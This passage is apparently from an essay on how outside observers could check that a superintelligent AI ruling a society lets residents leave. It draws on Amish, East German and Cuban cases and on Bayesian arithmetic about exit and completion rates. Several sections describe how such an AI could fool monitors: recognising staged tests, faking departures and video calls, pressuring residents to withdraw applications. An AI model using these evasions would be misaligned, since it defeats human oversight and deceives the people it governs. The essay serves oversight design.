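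Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimated that for every 23 people given a friendlier version instead of a more distant one, one more person would show this pattern. The effect is modest, and it came after a month with a model much weaker than a superintelligence, but an investigator could look for the same pattern among residents. Besides asking residents whether they want to stay, the investigator should ask separately whether they enjoy their lives, and somebody should check whether they are actually doing well.

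### The hypothesis of preference inversion

The last stage of dependence might be that people no longer mind it. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) call this preference inversion in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*. They apply the term to someone who prefers to leave a task to AI, can no longer do it acceptably alone, and denies or plays down the loss. A man who prefers to rely on his phone for directions and can't navigate without it meets the definition if he insists that his sense of direction is as good as ever. If he knows he can't navigate alone and doesn't care, he is delegating rationally.

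Nobody has yet shown that preference inversion happens. Margondai and colleagues propose testing their wider model by following people with and without AI help for a long time and regularly having them work unaided. If skills simply fade with disuse, performance should decline gradually. Under their model, each person would instead perform fairly well until some threshold and then get worse quickly. People would reach the threshold at different times, so a group's average could decline gradually even if every individual's performance dropped suddenly. Researchers would therefore have to examine each person's results.

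A community that practised running its farms and clinics every year would produce some of this information anyway. Residents could predict how well they would do before each practice. Doing much worse than they predicted would suggest that they had lost more than they realised, but it wouldn't show that they were wrong to want to stay. The definition is also easy to abuse, since a critic can accuse any satisfied resident of denying her loss and then treat her disagreement as further evidence of denial.

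### The Amish decision

Children born into a society run by a superintelligence would have no earlier life to compare it with, and the AI might have taught them everything they knew. The closest human comparison may be the Amish, a Christian group in North America who limit their use of modern technology and raise their children largely apart from the surrounding society.

Amish children usually leave school after eighth grade, at about 14. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled that the state couldn't make them stay longer. At about 16 they begin rumspringa, a period of "running around" with other young people. Some buy cars or go to wild parties, but most live at home and spend their weekends with Amish friends. They then decide whether to be baptised, typically between 18 and their early twenties. Someone who declines can usually leave and still visit home. The church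 normally excommunicates anyone who leaves after baptism, and their family may refuse to eat at the same table as them.

The Young Center at Elizabethtown College, which studies the Amish, estimates that about 85% or more of Amish children eventually join the church. Defenders see joining as a real decision. The Amish reject infant baptism because they think people must choose the faith as adults. The majority in *Yoder* also noted that Amish children learn practical skills and saw no evidence that those who left would be unable to support themselves.

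Justice William Douglas, dissenting in part, wrote that the Court should have asked the children what they wanted, since one of them might want to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer. In *The Riddle of Amish Culture*, the sociologist Donald Kraybill describes young people's choice to join the church as partly an illusion, because an Amish childhood steers them so strongly towards it. He thinks believing they chose freely also makes them more willing to obey the church's rules as adults. As Okin and Fagan argued about other communities, the people with the most reason to leave may be the least prepared to.

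In the settlement around Holmes County, Ohio, the strict Andy Weaver churches have kept more than nine in ten of their children, while the more permissive New Order churches have kept about six in ten. Strict communities may be closer-knit and more satisfying, or they may leave their children less able to live anywhere else. Neither this comparison nor the 85% figure shows which explanation is right.

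An outsider who wanted to know whether a young woman was staying in her church by choice would have to ask about her rather than about the church. Has she met anyone who left, and does she know how they are doing? Could she find a job and a room in the nearest town? Would her parents still have her to dinner? The outsider would also want to hear from people who considered leaving but stayed, because they could say whether they had found a good reason or had just been frightened.

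An Amish teenager has some advantages over a child in a society run by a superintelligence. She learns English, sees her neighbours' cars and can talk to the cashier at the supermarket. A single AI might be the other child's teacher, doctor and best friend. Teenagers already confide in much less capable systems. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media, in which a third of the American teenagers surveyed had chosen an AI companion over a person for a serious conversation.

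The Amish also have to do something to stay, since a young man who never gets round to being baptised doesn't become a member of the church. Under a superintelligence, people who never thought about the question would stay by default. The agreement could instead call for every young adult to decide after seeing what each choice involved, though many would probably just sign whatever their friends had signed.

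### Helping people to decide

Children could have some teachers who don't work for the AI. Like the teachers in Alexander's archipelago, they would explain how to leave, but they would also have to teach children how to check a claim when the easiest way to check anything is to ask the AI. Finding such teachers would get harder with each generation, because the AI would have educated them too. Some could come from a refuge or a rival's society, but they would have their own biases. Parents might also object to these teachers if the AI taught mathematics better.

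Children could also learn from people who have left. But the people who write home are not typical. Someone who is thriving may boast, and someone who regrets leaving may be too embarrassed to say so. Schools could give children a fairer picture by inviting speakers chosen by lot from everyone who has left, including those who came back.

A trial period outside would test whether people can manage without the AI and let them find out whether they like it there. It should be long enough for the first discomfort to pass. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people gradually warmed to the more distant versions of the AI, so someone who left a very charming AI might feel worse in the first week than in the third month. A full year would also include a winter. Somebody other than the AI should choose the place, since almost anyone would want to go home after a year in a harsh one. Secret subsidies would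 also mislead people, by making life outside seem easier than it is.

A right to return would make people more willing to try. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 30% chance that life outside would be better for her by 20 points a year and a 70% chance that it would be worse by 20. She expects to live another 40 years. If she can't come back, her expected result is

40 × (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 20) = −320,

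so she stays. If she can come back after a year, she loses 20 points only once if things go badly, and the result is

0.3 × 20 × 40 − 0.7 × 20 = 226.

She now has a good reason to go, although she still thinks she will probably dislike it. Her decision to stay in the first case is weak evidence of which life she would prefer, because she stayed to avoid a gamble she couldn't undo.

The terms of return would have to be settled before a person left. If she could still lose her house, her place in the queue for treatment or custody of her children, much of the risk of leaving would remain. But a generous right to return has a drawback for the people outside. If everyone in a settlement can go home when the harvest fails, its members may be unwilling to spend ten years learning to run a clinic.

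### Every upbringing shapes what people want

One could object that this asks too much. Nobody chooses her first language, and few people choose the religion or the food they grow up with. Parents everywhere try to shape what their children want. According to the Pew Research Center, about 35% of American adults have left the religion of their childhood, and hardly anyone concludes that the rest were not free to leave. If a choice counted as free only when nothing had shaped it, no society would allow free choice, including any that a resident might flee to.

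The objection succeeds against a demand for wants that nothing has shaped, but people can ask for less. The philosopher John Christman has proposed judging a want by its history, roughly by whether the person would accept how she came to have it if she looked at it clearly. A woman who learns that she loves music because her father sang to her will probably be pleased. She might feel differently if she learned that the AI had kept her cousin's letters from her for ten years. By this standard, an AI could bring children up to love their home, as parents do, provided the children would still accept that love if they found out how the AI had instilled it.

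A superintelligence might be able to pass this test dishonestly, by persuading her to approve of what it had done to her. Parents can try that too, but their daughter also learns from teachers, friends, novels and relatives who disagree with them, and she can check each against the others. If one AI supplied the lessons, the novels and most of the conversation, she would have no independent source to check it against. The case for outside teachers and former residents therefore holds even if they are no less biased than the AI, as long as the AI doesn't control what they tell her.

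## Whether exit rates show that the right is honoured

Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a resident's wish to stay was her own, but they could count the people who left. The exit rate is the share of a population that leaves in a given period. If 50,000 of a society's 10 million residents leave in a year, the rate is 0.5%. An observer can calculate the rate without understanding the AI or asking residents for opinions it may have shaped.

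However, very different societies can have the same exit rate. Leaving aside people whom the ruler expels,

exit rate = share who want to leave × share of those who try × share of attempts that succeed.

Suppose that in one society 1% of residents want to leave, half of them try in a given year, and every attempt succeeds. The exit rate is 0.5%. In a second society 40% want to leave, but only 5% of those dare to try, and guards stop three out of four attempts. The exit rate is again 0.5%. The completion rate, or share of attempts that succeed, is 100% in the first society and 25% in the second. A promise not to stop anyone applies to this part of the formula.

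### What low and high rates can mean

| What is happening | Exit rate | Does the ruler let people go? |
|---|---|---|
| Residents know their options and prefer to stay | Low | Yes |
| The ruler stops people who try to leave | Low | No |
| Life outside is dangerous or very poor | Low | Yes, but few people could use the right |
| Residents don't know that they may leave | Low | Perhaps, but hardly anyone asks |
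| The AI has persuaded residents to stay | Low | Perhaps, but hardly anyone asks |
| Good places outside compete for newcomers | High | Yes |
| The ruler treats people badly and doesn't need them | High | Yes |
| Residents fear that the border will soon close | High | For now |
| The ruler expels people it doesn't want | High | Only the people it wants to lose |

In the game described earlier, nobody leaves a ruler that needs its subjects and knows they could go, because it treats them well enough to keep them. Nobody leaves when there is nowhere to go, either. An exit rate of zero could therefore mean that the right protects people best or that it doesn't protect them at all. In the game, people leave only if the ruler doesn't need them and takes what they have, so a high rate may show that the ruler honours the right, but little else in the ruler's favour.

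A high exit rate does not always show that people are free to choose, either. When Idi Amin expelled Uganda's South Asian minority in 1972, departures from the country must have jumped, but the people expelled had no more choice than East Germans who were kept from leaving.

### East Germany before and after the Wall

East Germany, the communist German state (1949–1990), is a good test of what exit rates reveal because its borders changed suddenly and people on both sides kept records. About 2.7 million people left for the West between 1949 and August 1961, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Refugee Movement (1950–1963)*. The number who fled peaked at about 330,000 in 1953, the year of a workers' uprising. The country started with 18 million people, according to TIME's *East Germany* (1961), so the exit rate was about 1.8% in 1953 and averaged a little over 1% a year.

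Even at those rates, emigration left an acute labour shortage, and many of the people who left were young and well educated. The rates weren't evidence that the government respected a right to leave. It had made emigration illegal in 1952 and fortified the long border with West Germany, but people could still cross from East Berlin to West Berlin. In August 1961 the government closed that gap by building the Berlin Wall.

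The same archive's *Statistics on East German Resettlers, Refugees, and Escapees (1961–1990)* divides later departures into legal resettlers, refugees who went through other countries, people who got through the border fortifications, and political prisoners whom West Germany ransomed. A count along the same lines gives these totals for three nine-year periods:

| Period | All departures | With a permit | Through other countries | Across the fortified border | Ransomed |
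|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962–70 | 229,700 | 146,100 | 57,000 | 21,100 | 5,400 |
| 1971–79 | 131,200 | 85,400 | 27,600 | 7,800 | 10,400 |
| 1980–88 | 203,600 | 150,900 | 36,200 | 2,700 | 13,900 |

This comes to roughly one East German in a thousand each year. Someone who saw only these totals might have concluded that nearly everybody had settled down.

Figures on attempts would have corrected that impression. Well over 100,000 people tried to escape across the Wall or the border with West Germany between 1961 and 1988, and more than 600 of them died, according to the Berlin Senate Chancellery's *Victims of the Wall*. The state imprisoned more than 70,000 people for trying to escape, according to East Side Gallery Exhibition's *Building and Expanding the Wall*. An East German army study counted 4,956 people who tried to cross the border with West Germany between January 1974 and November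 1979, of whom only 229 (4.6%) got over the fence. Attempts by sea succeeded more often. DW's *Compelling attempts to escape the GDR* cites an estimate that, of more than 5,000 people who tried to escape across the Baltic after the Wall went up, 901 succeeded and at least 174 died.

A completion rate of 4.6% shows that people were trapped, whereas an exit rate of 0.1% could also mean that they were content. But the army had compiled the completion rate to find weak points in the border, and would hardly have given it to a foreign observer who asked.

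Even the number of departures varies by source. Chronik der Wende's *Flight from the Republic* says that just under 95,000 people fled between the building of the Wall and September 1989, while the two columns of unauthorised departures in the table add up to about 152,000. Lueders (2025), in *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain*, gives the average number of successful illegal crossings between 1976 and 1983 as 3,450 a year according to West German statistics and 800 according to internal East German statistics. Some of the difference may come from definitions, such as whether to count someone who visits a relative in West Germany and doesn't return.

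### Choosing who may leave

East Germany always let some people out, and it chose them carefully. Michel, Miller and Peters (2023) examined 540 files on East Berliners whose applications to emigrate were open at some point in the 1980s, in *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*. The authorities approved 29% of first applications. Applicants who had actively opposed the government, for example by protesting, were about 12 percentage points more likely to get permission than similar applicants who had not. People over 60 had a better than 60% chance of getting permission, compared with about 25% for everyone else. Professionals were less than half as likely to get it as unemployed people.

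Although the state preferred to let opponents leave, it was also more likely to put them under surveillance or in prison for applying. Michel and colleagues think the state used this punishment to identify the determined opponents before letting them leave. They reason that if protesting had been an easy way to get a permit, people who merely wanted to leave would have started protesting.

In late 1983, under pressure from West Germany and the Soviet Union, East Germany relaxed its exit rules. By Lueders's figures, which are higher than those in the table, departures rose from an average of 32,800 a year to 74,000 in 1984. But officials still decided who could go, and they saw the change as a chance to remove "enemies, criminal elements, and other incorrigibles". The higher exit rate was therefore poor evidence that East Germany respected the right to leave much more than before.

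The plan worked only briefly. A few years later, people in the places that had lost the most residents were much more likely to try to cross the border illegally. Lueders suggests that the departures gave those who stayed contacts in the West and knowledge of how to get out. If so, an exit rate can rise because people left in earlier years, even if the ruler treats everyone as before.

### The end of the quiet

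In May 1989 Hungary began to open its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way to the West through a country they could visit. Crowds were soon demonstrating in Leipzig and East Berlin, and on 9 November the Wall opened. According to Clark and colleagues, most observers had taken citizens' long silence to mean that the East German government was stable and had little need of their support. *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (Pfaff, 2006) describes a revolution so swift that it surprised many specialists.

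Clark and colleagues warn that loyalty, which in their game means staying and saying nothing, is a sign of weakness and can't be read as support. They add that it doesn't show whether the government needs its people, since even a government that does can ignore them if they have nowhere to go.

*Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (Hirschman, 1993) revisits Hirschman's theory to explain how mass flight and mass demonstrations together brought down the government. Some demonstrators chanted "We want out" and others "We're staying here". When Hirschman asked activists in Leipzig what staying meant, some told him "we're staying although we don't like it", and others "you won't get rid of us". In an exit rate, all of them would have counted as people who chose to remain.

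East Germany differs from a society run by a superintelligence in two relevant ways. West Germany was rich and gave East Germans citizenship automatically, so a single gap in the border was enough for large numbers of them to leave. The East German government also needed its workers. An AI that needed nobody might let everyone go, or might be able to keep its exit figures looking good for much longer than 28 years.

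### What an observer can infer from a low rate

A short calculation shows how little an observer learns from a low exit rate. Its inputs are illustrative guesses, and so are those in the calculations that follow. Suppose she starts out thinking that the AI is equally likely to honour the right to leave and to block it. If the AI honours the right, she expects an exit rate under 1% with probability 0.7, because most people stay where they are. If the AI blocks people, she expects such a rate with probability 0.95. The rate turns out to be under 1%. The probability that the AI honours the right is now

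(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.42.

Her estimate has fallen from 50% to 42%, so the low rate counts only slightly against the AI. Her starting point matters more. Lueders cites figures showing that 79% of today's autocracies restrict their citizens' travel abroad in some way, compared with 4% of democracies. If she started at 21%, the share of human autocracies without such restrictions, the same evidence would lower her estimate to about 16%.

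She would learn less from ten years of low rates than she might expect, because the years aren't independent. If residents stayed in the first year because they liked their homes, they would probably stay in the second for the same reason. If she started from 50% and mistakenly treated each year as fresh evidence, she would end up below 5%.

On these numbers, a rate of 1% or more would be stronger evidence. It has probability 0.3 if the AI honours the right and 0.05 if it doesn't, so seeing it would raise her confidence that the AI honours the right from 50% to about 86%. This inference works only if the AI doesn't know how she reasons. If it does, it can push the rate over 1% by expelling people, whether or not anyone is free to leave.

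### Counting the attempts that succeed

Observers could instead measure the completion rate by offering randomly chosen residents enough money to leave and recording what share of those who set out arrive. Residents could decline the offer, and those who left could come back.

Say that 300 people set out and all 300 arrive. A ruler that honours the right lets 99.9% of attempts succeed, with an occasional failure because vehicles break down even under a good government. A cheating ruler blocks 5% of attempts. The chance of 300 successes in a row is then

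0.999^300 ≈ 0.74 under the honest ruler, and

0.95^300 ≈ 0.0000002 under the cheating one.

The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the ruler is honest, is about 3.6 million. An observer who started at even odds would be almost certain that the AI was letting people go. By comparison, the likelihood ratio for the low exit rate was 0.7/0.95, or about 0.74.

The observers have to choose the 300 participants, because an AI would pick people it didn't mind losing. Even a random sample can miss cheating if the AI stops only a few people from leaving. If it wants to keep only 1,000 people out of a million, such as its best engineers and the organisers of a strike, a random sample of 300 has about a 74% chance of including none of them. Observers should therefore choose extra participants from the groups that the ruler has most reason to keep. In East Germany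 these would have included doctors and nurses, whom officials refused to release on the grounds that patients would suffer.

Observers would also have to look at who declined. If the AI could talk every engineer on the list out of taking part, observers could learn nothing about engineers from a perfect completion rate among everyone else.

### Tests that the ruler can recognise

The figure of 3.6 million assumes that the cheating ruler treats a test like any other attempt. Suppose it recognises 99% of the tests and lets those people leave, while still blocking 5% of the attempts it believes are real. Each test now succeeds with probability 0.9995, and the chance of 300 successes is about 0.86. The honest ruler's chance is still 0.74, so the likelihood ratio is 0.74/0.86, which is also about 0.86. The perfect record is now slight evidence of cheating, because the cheating ruler prevents accidents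 in the tests it recognises, while the honest ruler has ordinary accidents.

| Share of tests that a cheating ruler recognises | Likelihood ratio after 300 successes | Belief that the right is honoured, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.6 million | Over 99.99% |
| 50% | About 1,500 | 99.9% |
| 90% | 3.3 | 77% |
| 99% | 0.86 | 46% |

Running more tests helps only if the ruler fails to recognise enough of them. If it recognises 90%, about 1,150 successes in a row would bring the likelihood ratio to 100. If it recognises more than 98%, each further success is slight evidence against it, so no number of successes can show that it honours the right.

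There is already concern that today's AI models can recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for its model GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) reports that the model showed more signs of recognising tests. Much simpler software can do it too. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads.

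Completion rates are therefore much better evidence than exit rates, but only if the staged tests look like real attempts to leave. The AI could easily spot a resident who suddenly received a travel grant from foreign observers. If every resident already had exit money, held by someone other than the AI, having money to leave would not give her away. Observers could instead follow a random sample of people who had decided to leave for their own reasons. The AI might still work out whom they were following, since it might hear everything the observers said to each other.

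The safest approach might be to follow everyone who sets out to leave. The AI would then gain nothing by recognising who was being observed, because it could appear to honour the right only by letting them all go. Following everyone would take many more observers, and it still wouldn't show what had happened to people who gave up before setting out.

### Honest signals

Economists and biologists who study signalling ask when an observer should believe a sign that someone wants her to believe. Here, an honest signal is an observable sign that a ruler breaking the agreement would lose more by giving than a ruler keeping it would. A ten-year guarantee on a car works this way. A firm that makes good cars seldom has to pay for repairs, but a firm that makes bad ones would go broke offering the same terms. Buyers can use the guarantee to tell the two firms apart if being trusted is worth more than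 the guarantee costs the good firm and less than it costs the bad one.

By this standard, a low exit rate is worthless as evidence, because a ruler can easily produce one by stopping people from leaving. Announcing that anyone may leave is equally easy for a ruler that honours the right and one that does not. A high exit rate is not much better evidence, since the people leaving may be critics whom the ruler wanted gone and expelled.

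How well a high completion rate shows that the right is honoured depends on how well the AI recognises tests, the attempts that observers are following. Suppose 20,000 residents try to leave in a year and the AI would like to block 5% of them, or 1,000 people. If it can't tell which attempts are tests, it has to let all 1,000 leave to be sure of a clean record. If it can identify the 300 tests, it has to let only about 15 of the 1,000 leave. An AI that valued being trusted as much as keeping 100 of these people would let 15 leave for the sake of a clean record, but not all 1,000.

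An AI that doesn't need anybody loses nothing by letting people leave. A perfect record of letting them go would be good evidence that residents had been able to leave, but weak evidence that they could leave later, when the AI might have a reason to stop them. For years almost anyone in East Germany could reach the West through Berlin, and a test of that route would have succeeded even the day before the government closed the border in August 1961.

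To signal that it would keep its promise to let people leave, an AI would have to give up something it would need to break that promise. It could hand the border road, the vehicles and the guard posts to people who didn't answer to it. An AI that meant to keep its promise would lose little by this, but one that meant to trap people would have to take everything back in full view. The signal is weak if that would not be hard to do, and a superintelligence with an army of machines might retake a road within hours.

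### How a ruler could improve its figures

If an agreement sets a target for any of these figures, the AI has a reason to meet it even in ways that don't help residents. If the agreement required at least 1% of the population to leave each year, for example, the AI could push out people who were old, ill or troublesome. During the Mariel boatlift of 1980, when many Cubans left by sea for the United States, the Cuban government included political prisoners, criminals and people with chronic illnesses among those leaving. A maximum exit rate, meant to show that residents were happy, would be worse because it would reward the AI for keeping people in.

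A target for the completion rate would give the AI an incentive to keep failed attempts out of the count. In the East Berlin files, officials approved 29% of first applications and formally rejected 34%. The other 37% ended in withdrawal, often under pressure, or without a decision. The success rate is therefore 29% of all applications, but 46% of those that were formally decided. An AI that persuaded residents to withdraw applications that were going to fail could report a completion rate close to 100%, and those residents might even say that they had changed their minds.

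The AI could also stage departures. A hundred loyal residents could drive across the border in front of cameras and return unseen a month later. Or they could settle in a village that the AI secretly supplied, where observers would find them doing well.

Reports from people who have left are just as easy to fake. East German officials showed applicants letters in which refugees begged to be allowed back, and the applicants had no easy way to check them. A superintelligence could give a mother a convincing video call from a daughter who had never reached the border. The mother might ask about something only the two of them should know, but an AI that had been in the house since her daughter was born would know it too. A visit in person would be much harder to fake, which is a reason for the agreement to let people who leave come back to see their families.

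### Other things to count, and who could count them

Several measures together would be harder to manipulate than one, because improving one figure often worsens another. For instance, if the AI expels sick people to raise the exit rate, a smaller share of those who leave will survive their first year outside.

| Measure | What it could reveal | How it could mislead | Who could collect it without the AI's help |
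|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | Delays that a completion rate hides | People may give up before they make a formal request | Applicants who keep dated copies |
| Who leaves | Whether the AI holds some groups back or pushes others out | Some groups may simply be keener to go | Officials where people arrive |
| Return rate | Whether people regret leaving | It is low if life outside is good, but also if the AI won't take people back | Families, and the places people left to come home |
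| Survival outside | Whether people have a liveable place to go | Healthy people may leave first, or the AI may help in secret | Doctors and neighbours outside |

East German officials often preferred to leave an application to emigrate undecided, which kept the person in the country without adding to the rejections. Waiting times would have revealed much of this, since some applicants in the files had first asked to leave in 1972 and still had open cases in the 1980s.

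Return rates are hard to interpret unless people are free to come back. On the night the Berlin Wall opened, officers at one crossing had orders to pick out the more aggressive people in the crowd and let them through with a special stamp meant to bar them from ever returning. In the statistics, those people would have looked like emigrants who were happy to stay away.

The most reliable counts of East German departures came from the West, where the East German government could neither reduce nor delay them. TIME reported one such count, of 46,367 people seeking asylum in the first three months of 1961. A refuge or a rival AI's society could keep a similar register of arrivals. A rival might have reasons to exaggerate, though, so human observers should be able to meet the people on its list.

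To find out how many people set out but never arrived, residents would need their own list of departures to compare with the register of arrivals. A committee in each district could record the name of everyone who was about to leave, perhaps on paper, and couriers could carry the lists to the destination and check them against the register. If 1,000 people were on the residents' lists and 940 had arrived, the observers would have 60 names to look for. Some of those people might have changed their minds, and a few might have had accidents. But if 40 of the 60 were doctors, that might mean doctors were being kept from leaving, and the observers could visit their families first.
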